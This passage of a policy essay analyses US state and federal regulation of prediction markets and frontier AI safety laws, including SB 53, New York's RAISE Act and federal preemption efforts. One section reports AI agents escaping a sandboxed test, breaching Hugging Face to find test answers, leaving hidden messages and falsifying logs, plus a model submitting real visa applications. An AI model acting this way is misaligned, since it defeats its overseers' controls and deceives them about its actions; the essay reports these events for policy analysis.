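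The states mainly argue that sports betting was theirs to regulate. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal law that had stopped most of them from legalising it. New Jersey won that case after years of litigation, and most states have since licensed sportsbooks. If Dodd-Frank had already given the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over bets on games in 2010, then apparently nobody involved in the case had noticed, and the litigation would have been pointless.

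Tribes have a separate stake. A 1988 federal law lets them run casinos on their land under agreements with states, and many share the revenue with the state in return for exclusive rights. An app that sells sports contracts everywhere, including on reservations, makes those rights worth less. In Utah, 23 tribes and gaming associations moved to support the state.

Former officials disagree as well. Elizabeth Prelogar, who was President Biden's Solicitor General, wrote a brief that one of Kalshi's lawyers welcomed as proof that the issue was "not a D versus R" one. Gary Gensler reached the opposite conclusion in a brief in Kalshi's Tennessee case, according to The American Prospect's *Economic Hit Men for Gambling Apps* (2026). Gensler chaired the CFTC from 2009 to 2014, when Congress wrote the swap definition and the agency wrote Rule 40.11. His recollection of their purpose has no legal force,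 but few people were better placed to know whether anyone at the CFTC thought they gave the agency authority over sports betting.

### What would replace the states' rules?

The CFTC does regulate these exchanges, which must keep customers' money safe, watch for manipulation, limit conflicts of interest and refuse contracts that are easy to rig. The exchanges also do some of the policing themselves. In April 2026 Kalshi suspended three congressional candidates for what Reuters called "political insider trading". A state gaming board might have less experience with that sort of abuse than a futures regulator.

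State betting rules have other aims, and in its complaint against Wisconsin, the CFTC offers no federal equivalent for several of them. A rule against market manipulation doesn't protect customers from losing more than they can afford in an honest market. Most states with legal sports betting require customers to be 21, while Kalshi accepts them at 18. States also commonly require sportsbooks to turn away people who have asked to be barred from betting, and to help pay for addiction treatment.

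The clearest difference is in taxes. New York takes 51 per cent of what online sportsbooks keep after paying winners, but an exchange that earns fees from similar customers does not owe this tax. This also gives states a financial reason to fight, although it cannot explain Utah's opposition, since Utah licenses no gambling and collects no betting tax.

The CFTC may yet fill some of these gaps. It sent exchanges an advisory letter on prediction markets in March 2026 and asked the public for ideas about new rules. By July it had proposed a rule. More than forty attorneys general signed a letter opposing the proposal, which The Salt Lake Tribune described as letting prediction markets operate "unfettered." The agency had sued nine states over its exclusive authority before it finalized its new rules.

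DraftKings and FanDuel, the two largest licensed sportsbooks, opened their own prediction markets in December 2025, before the legal dispute was resolved. They offer sports contracts mainly in states where they cannot legally take bets.

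## State AI safety laws as experiments, 2024 to 2026

In 1925 Oklahoma made anyone who wanted to open an ice plant prove that the area needed one. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that one state could "serve as a laboratory" and test a new economic policy without endangering the rest of the country. Opponents of preemption have relied on the phrase ever since. The Oklahoma law was an awkward example, though, because it protected existing ice companies from new competitors.

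A state safety experiment can show whether firms can meet a requirement and whether officials learn something useful from it. It can also show whether the requirement prevents harm, but this is much harder when serious accidents are rare.

The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman doubted that states would experiment enough. In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), she argued that politicians who want to keep their seats have little reason to try risky policies. They take the blame if a policy fails, and other states can copy a successful one without taking the risk, so each state has a reason to wait for another to go first.

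Brandeis also assumed that an experiment would stay inside the state, which is rarely true of AI. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a large state can in effect set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the top 50 private AI companies as Californian. If several states write different rules, developers also have to pay to comply with all of them. The risks cross borders too, so a state whose rule prevents an accident bears the cost of that rule, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

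### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. It would have made developers assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep the ability to shut a model down. According to the news site Mission Local, eight of the state's members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

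Newsom then asked a group of researchers for advice, which they published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used their recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to:

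- publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect their models from theft, and then follow it;
- review the framework every year, and publish and justify any major change within 30 days;
- summarise their risk assessments and any outside evaluators' involvement when they release a model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

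A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

Under California's law, each company writes its own safety framework and must follow it. The state does not set how safe a model must be, so a company that promises less has less to comply with. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. That is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

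Lawmakers had considered a stronger version. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped the attorney general's power to write detailed rules. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections. The final version mainly covers employees who assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may get less protection.

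### New York moves closer to California, and Illinois adds audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the Act much closer to SB 53.

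| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Heaviest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Main overseer | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
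| Power to write detailed rules | Very limited | Broad |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

*New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gave a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The firm's alert on the amended law, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, gives $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can sue developers that make false statements or fail to report, but injured people can't sue under the Act.

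Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to write risk frameworks and undergo independent annual audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). California had dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 a year earlier. Illinois bills that pass in May normally take effect the following January, so the audits are unlikely to produce results soon.

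In September 2026 California passed two more laws on auditing, neither of which requires a developer to hire an auditor. One sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). If someone later sues an audited developer over harm from its AI, a court can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. The other law requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. Other states have mostly regulated particular uses of AI, as Colorado's AI Act and Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools do.

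### The breach that fell outside the reporting rules

The reporting rules got their first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. AI agents running on those models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to OpenAI's test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

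On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to evade the developer's controls, but only if:

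1. the model used deceptive techniques against the developer;
2. this happened outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour;
3. it showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. The first condition was less certain in July, when little was public about what the agents had done. Investigators later reported that agents had left hidden messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to show. The third condition was the hardest to satisfy, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a company may not know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and that a report is meant to start that investigation.

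New York and Illinois had copied California's definition word for word, so the breach arguably fell outside all three laws. The shared definition saves developers from applying three different tests to the same event, but it also meant that no state had a broader definition to compare with California's.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach, though he was running for Congress when he said this and had a reason to defend his bill. The bill would have required developers to report within 72 hours, even without an injury, when a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed whether this breach raised that risk. It is also unclear whether a yearly audit would have found a flaw in one test environment.

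California reacted fairly quickly. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to study a broader definition of reportable incidents, mandatory outside audits and a "kill switch". The resulting recommendations would let the state set baseline safety standards, order a dangerous model to be shut down, and limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Most of this would need new legislation.

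### No published count of incidents yet

California has not published the number of critical safety incidents that developers have reported. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual summaries, and the attorney general must summarise whistleblower reports. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. With so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep the summaries anonymous. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

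The safety frameworks are easier to check because they are public. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, so their existence is weak evidence that the law changed anything. The law's main contribution was to make it illegal for developers to break what had been voluntary promises. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI maintained that it had complied. An outsider could make that accusation only because the framework was public.

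Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, but no penalty under SB 53 has become public. Most of what outsiders know about the breach came not through the law but from OpenAI and from researchers at the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI allowed to investigate. The company limited them to an 18-day period beginning in late June, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

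The clearest result so far is that other states, but not Congress, have copied SB 53. In October 2026 three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance as covering near-misses and any case in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face breach would seem to qualify, as would an episode in which an Anthropic model, told to fill in a practice form, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's live website. The federal definition is therefore much broader than the states', but developers don't have to follow it.

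Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can approve a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but it breaks California law if it fails to meet them. This would reduce duplicate reporting without removing the state's power to enforce.

### What the rules cost, and who can afford them

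Developers' main complaint in 2025 was that many state rules would burden smaller companies. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," OpenAI wrote to Newsom that year. The thresholds in the final laws address much of this complaint, since few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations and fewer have $500 million in revenue. But a threshold based on computing power will miss capable models as developers learn to train them with less of it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, and each update could extend the law to more companies.

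There is little evidence of what complying with these laws costs AI developers. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI was describing the cost of making its systems safer after the breach, not of filing California's reports, and it gave no figure. Banks gave the Comptroller of the Currency specific estimates when they complained about state lending laws, but AI developers appear not to have published anything comparable. The documents that SB 53 requires probably cost little compared with training a frontier model, but mandatory audits and constant monitoring would cost more.

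OpenAI has also changed its position. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that such rules could be a "moat" that protects established developers from newer ones, but might still be necessary. Oklahoma's ice law also protected established companies from new competitors. A legislature can reduce this effect in AI laws by exempting companies whose models pose little risk.

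Other critics think the laws demand too little. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends a modest start, arguing that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Hugging Face breach partly supports both views. Disclosure rules are useful only if they cover the events that matter, but legislators in 2025 would have had trouble writing a detailed rule for this kind of attack.

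Supporters of the state laws argue that nobody else in the United States has imposed safety duties on these developers by statute. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes Pritzker as saying that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation". The limits that OpenAI placed on its outside investigators are good evidence for the supporters' argument. A company that invites investigators can decide what they may examine, but a regulator with its own legal powers would not have to accept such limits.

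The case for federal rules is strongest on national security. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, still thinks Congress should act rather than the states, and has called for a federal AI safety institute. Arnold and Llerena support stronger reporting but doubt that states have the expertise or resources for the most serious security risks. They also criticise limits on what states can share. SB 53, for example, expressly lets officials send incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but does not mention sharing the summaries of risks from internal use, which may contain the earliest warnings about unreleased models.

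### Which lessons need more than one state

Economists could measure the effects of state mortgage laws because the same bank made different loans in different states. OpenAI's models are largely the same in Illinois and Ohio, so if Illinois's audits make them safer, they become safer in Ohio too. Comparing accidents across states would therefore show almost nothing about whether audits work.

States can still learn from one another about how to run a reporting system. Once New York's law takes effect, a developer may have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Officials could compare the two reports to see whether the earlier one gave useful warning or was too rushed to include the important facts. Illinois's auditors may find failures that companies left out of their own disclosures, which would be evidence for requiring audits elsewhere.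 New York may also be able to fix some problems by writing new rules, while California usually has to pass another law.

Other lessons depend more on having a large pool of incidents than on having different rules. Hoefer argues that a shared body of reports could show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming behaviour in tests rarely leads to harm. A single federal rule could provide this better than three states with partial records, if it were binding, covered near-misses and led to published data. It would also need to give candid reports some protection, because companies will write less if every admission can be used against them in court.

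In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues (2026) expect California's experience to provide evidence for federal policy as well as for other states. The first useful evidence should come in 2027, when California starts summarising its reports and New York starts collecting its own. If Congress displaced both laws before then, it would lose most of that evidence. The courts similarly ended Minnesota's stricter reactor limits before the plant had operated under them.

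## Federal challenges to state AI laws without a federal AI statute, December 2025 to December 2026

Congress has left the California and New York laws in place, but on 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). He called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would forbid conflicting state laws. Until Congress passed one, he wanted federal agencies to use their existing powers against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws.

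The earlier regulators could each cite a statute that put them in charge of reactors, banks, telephones or futures. No federal body has a comparable statute for AI, so the administration had to look for other legal grounds.

### What the order told each agency to do

| Body | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
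| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Deny some federal broadband money to states with listed laws | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that change AI outputs | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |

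The Commerce list must at least include laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment. The second category could cover the disclosure and reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois.

The broadband money comes from a programme of about $42 billion that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. States with listed laws would lose their share of any remaining money not meant for building networks. Trump also told agencies to consider attaching a similar condition to their other discretionary grants. A state with an offending law could still qualify if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant.

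A funding condition doesn't displace a state's law, because the state can refuse the money and keep the law. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can add conditions only if Congress has let it. Trump therefore limited the broadband condition to what federal law allows.

He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress, which was not to preempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state government's own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the bill, so the Justice Department's task force can still challenge a state law on child safety.

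### Why every state law stayed in force

An executive order directs federal officials, and it can override state law only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. Trump's order does not declare any state law invalid. It requires officials to act "consistent with applicable law" and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that stopped filing reports in California could not use the order as a defence.

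The order could direct officials to use powers they held under other laws, such as the Justice Department's power to sue. Those officials still had to identify some federal law that overrode the state's. Trump suggested arguing that existing federal regulations preempt the state law, that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that it is otherwise unlawful. Preemption was the hardest argument to use because few federal rules on AI existed for a state law to conflict with.

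### The argument from costs and interstate commerce

The administration first argues that complying with up to fifty sets of rules is costly, and Trump argued that this cost would fall hardest on start-ups. State legislatures considered more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and around 1,400 in the first half of 2026, according to the *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). A small company has to track these bills to find out which ones will affect it.

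The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It noted that more than 80 per cent of the bills failed, and that most covered narrow subjects such as deepfakes or chatbots for children. EPIC also noted that California has some of the most AI laws and still has most of the country's AI companies. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company that moved to Texas would probably still have to follow state rules to do business in California. Trump's order doesn't estimate what state AI laws cost.

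The constitutional argument is that some states regulate beyond their borders. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. The argument seems to fit AI because one large state's rules can affect models sold across the country.

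The Supreme Court made the argument harder to win in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, and nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. The justices let the law stand, holding that large effects in other states are not enough to make a state law invalid. California's SB 53 treats Californian developers the same as others, so a challenger would probably have to show that its burdens clearly outweigh its benefits, which would be difficult without published compliance costs.

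### The Justice Department joins xAI against Colorado

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. According to her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), she or someone she chose would chair it, and its members would include representatives of the Solicitor General and the Civil Division. In November the department set up a separate AI task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

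The first target was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the only state law that Trump had singled out in the order. The Act covered "high-risk" systems that companies use for decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and make disclosures. Developers had to tell the state attorney general within 90 days if they learned that a system had discriminated or probably had. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* gave the penalty as $20,000 per violation. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

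On 9 April xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado in a case involving developers' free speech rights. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. The motion was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

The department based its complaint entirely on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how states can treat people differently by race or sex. It did not argue preemption. Suppose a hiring system recommends 30 of every 100 men who apply and 20 of every 100 women, although nobody designed it to consider sex. Lawyers call such a gap disparate impact. Colorado's Act pressured the developer to close it, and the department argued that the state was therefore forcing companies to discriminate. The department also objected to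 the Act's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

The department's objection to the exemption seems stronger than its main argument. A developer can often reduce disparate impact without treating any applicant differently by sex, for example by removing a test that has little to do with the job. Federal law has also let workers sue employers over disparate impact for more than fifty years, so a court that accepted the main argument would cast doubt on federal law as well as Colorado's.

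The equal protection claim also had a procedural advantage. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases about race, sex, religion or national origin if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site, reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed a one-page certificate and that Judge Daniel Domenico allowed the government to join the case the same day.

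The court never ruled on the argument. Colorado agreed not to enforce the Act for the time being, and on 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case. It set xAI's deadline to ask for an injunction at 28 days after the state adopted final rules or replaced the Act.

On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the 2024 Act, which never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. Businesses must document these tools and be open about their use, and consumers get certain rights. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

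### A judge leaves Minnesota's nudification ban in force

Minnesota banned AI tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Legislators passed the ban 197 to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). In July xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

xAI argued that Minnesota's nudification ban violates the First Amendment because it covers too much, with a definition of nudity that could include shirtless men, people in swimwear and political satire. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law* described one of the company's examples, an AI image of Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois and Chris Christie, a former governor of New Jersey, as sumo wrestlers. xAI also objected to the penalties. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against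 Minnesota nudification law* reported its calculation that a company whose users made 100,000 illegal images could owe $50 billion, or $500,000 an image.

Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July to stop the ban from taking effect the next day. In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). This was a much smaller role than the department had in Colorado, where it was a party.

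On 4 September Frank denied xAI a preliminary injunction. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reported that he found xAI had not shown the immediate, irreparable harm required, and that the public interest strongly favoured leaving the ban in force. He did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment. He also thought xAI had waited too long to sue, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI gave notice the same day that it would appeal to the Eighth Circuit, which ruled against Minnesota's reactor limits in 1971.

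The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the ban is constitutional. It does show that federal support did not get xAI an early injunction.

eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reported that the ban had some effect on Grok even before the ruling, and warned that users in different states might increasingly get different versions of one product. This supports the administration's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but a company can block a feature in one state, much as Kalshi blocked its markets in Utah. Training a separate model for each state would be far more expensive, so the complaint is stronger against laws that govern how developers build and test models.

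The Justice Department also tried and failed to end a pollution suit against xAI by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The attempt is evidence of the department's support for the company, but it has little bearing on state AI laws, because private parties rather than a state brought the case.

### The FTC calls some state laws a cause of deception

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The order gave the agency until 11 March to explain how that ban could preempt state AI laws. The agency published a proposed policy statement on 1 July, nearly four months late, after its commissioners approved it 2–0.

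The FTC (2026) argued that a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the theory, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies lead users to expect that a system will try to do what they ask, accurately and faithfully.
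2. A company deceives those users if it secretly steers the system towards some other goal, such as an ideological one. An honest mistake caused by the limits of the technology does not count.
3. A state law that makes companies liable for discriminatory outcomes may push them to steer their systems in this way.
4. A company cannot excuse deception by pointing to the state law. If the state law requires the deception, Section 5 overrides it.

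Colorado was the FTC's main example. Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed the law at the centre of the dispute. But the FTC also criticised the replacement, because it could still make AI companies liable when customers' use of their products results in discrimination.

The theory is weakest between its third and fourth steps. If a developer adjusts its hiring system to comply with Colorado's law and tells every employer that it has done so, nobody has deceived the employers, and the developer has obeyed both governments. The FTC accepts that disclosure can prevent deception, but wants it to be prominent and repeated, not "buried in terms of service". Arnold & Porter thought it unclear whether a general notice that a system follows anti-discrimination law would be enough. The FTC could also argue that such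 state laws obstruct Section 5's purpose even when a company can comply with both, but a court would then have to accept the FTC's very broad view of what users expect.

EPIC replied that obeying a state consumer law is not deceptive, and that disobeying one is more likely to be. Many state AI laws require companies to tell people when AI has helped make a decision or produce an image, which leaves consumers better informed. EPIC also argued that only Congress can preempt state AI laws. This is slightly overstated, because an agency can preempt state law by rule if Congress has authorized it to. But the FTC proposed a policy statement, which does not bind courts. The Food and Drug Administration had a stronger basis for claiming preemption in *Wyeth*, since it had approved the drug label in question, and the Supreme Court still gave its claim no weight.

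Some opposition came from groups that often resist government regulation of technology. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, had argued before the proposal appeared that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law". The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. It also warned that the vague wording would let officials pressure developers informally.

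The FTC stopped taking comments on 31 July and appears not to have adopted a final version. Even if it does, the theory would barely affect the laws on AI safety, because a developer can publish a safety framework, report an incident or hire an auditor without changing its model's answers.

### Commerce and the FCC

The parts of the order that could threaten safety laws most directly belong to Commerce and the FCC, and they appear to have produced much less than the Justice Department's part. It is unclear whether Commerce has published its list of onerous laws or imposed the broadband condition. The Justice Department did not need the list to act in Colorado and Minnesota, but the rest of the order depends on it. A state cannot lose broadband money over a listed law until the list exists, and the FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes it.

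The FCC was already interested in state AI laws before the order. In 2025 it opened a proceeding on barriers to building wired networks. EPIC and two other groups filed comments in it on 18 December, opposing what EPIC later called an "attempt to preempt state level AI policy". A group of state attorneys general had filed the day before. The FCC does not appear to have adopted a rule or order displacing a state AI law.

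A federal reporting standard would be the most direct replacement for the incident reports that California and New York require. But after *Mozilla v. FCC*, the FCC would probably first have to find a statute that lets it regulate AI developers, which generally don't provide telephone, radio or cable service.

### Did pressure change state laws where no court had ruled?

The federal government appears to have won no court ruling against a state AI law in the order's first year. But Colorado abandoned the law the administration disliked most, so xAI avoided that law's requirements without having to prove anything in court. If federal pressure caused this, the order was more effective than its court record suggests.

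The timing gives some support to that view. Trump criticised Colorado's law by name in December. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, a week after the Justice Department joined the case, and the state Senate passed it six days later. Squire Patton Boggs attributed the replacement effort partly to pressure from the administration.

But Colorado officials had wanted to change the law for years. Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed it in 2024, and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who would have had to defend it in court, had called it "really problematic". Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) noted that a state working group published the outline of a much narrower law on 17 March 2026. That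 was three weeks before xAI sued and more than five weeks before the Justice Department intervened. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quoted Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new law, as saying of the old one, "It was pretty aggressive".

The main outline of the new law predated the lawsuit, so the lawsuit cannot explain it. The lawsuit might explain why legislators succeeded in 2026 after failing in 2025, but they also faced a deadline, because the session ended in mid-May and the old law was due to take effect on 30 June. The executive order came before the working group's outline and may have influenced it. Federal pressure probably hastened a retreat that Colorado's leaders already wanted. The retreat did not satisfy the administration, since the FTC criticised the new law less than two months after Polis signed it.

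States that were happier with their laws kept regulating AI. Illinois required independent audits seven months after the order, and California passed two more AI laws in September. New York narrowed its RAISE Act in March but kept the duty to report incidents. In November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate possible harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

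These examples don't rule out less visible effects. If a legislator drops a bill because the state might lose a grant, there is little record of it, and EPIC counts only bills that were introduced. Such effects would probably be strongest in states that depend heavily on federal money and have few lawyers to spare for a long case against the Justice Department, rather than in California or New York.

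## Proposals for a federal AI authority and what they would leave to states

No federal body has statutory power over AI developers, but the federal government has started to influence which models they release and when. Several proposals in Congress would go further, and the most detailed of them would create a regulator.

### Licensing without a licensing law

In early June 2026 President Trump asked AI developers, by executive order, to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The online law journal Just Security pointed out that the order describes this as voluntary and cites no statute that would let the administration require a licence.

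Within two weeks the government used a compulsory power, export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called "chaotic". Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies, apparently at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

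An October analysis in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached the same conclusion in June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, added that the administration had reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it.

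None of this displaces state AI laws. A request to delay a release isn't federal law, even if it is hard to refuse. The export controls are binding, but they restrict who can use a model, so a developer can obey them and still publish a safety framework and report incidents to California. A conflict would arise only if a state required something that Commerce had forbidden, such as publishing controlled technical details.

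### What the White House asked Congress to do

On 20 March 2026, the White House issued a legislative framework urging Congress to adopt a federal rulebook for AI. The framework did not itself change the law, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explained. According to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), the White House wanted broad preemption of state AI laws and "light-touch" regulation by existing agencies. If Congress enacted only this, developers could escape a state safety rule without coming under a federal one, because no existing agency clearly has the power to write such a rule.

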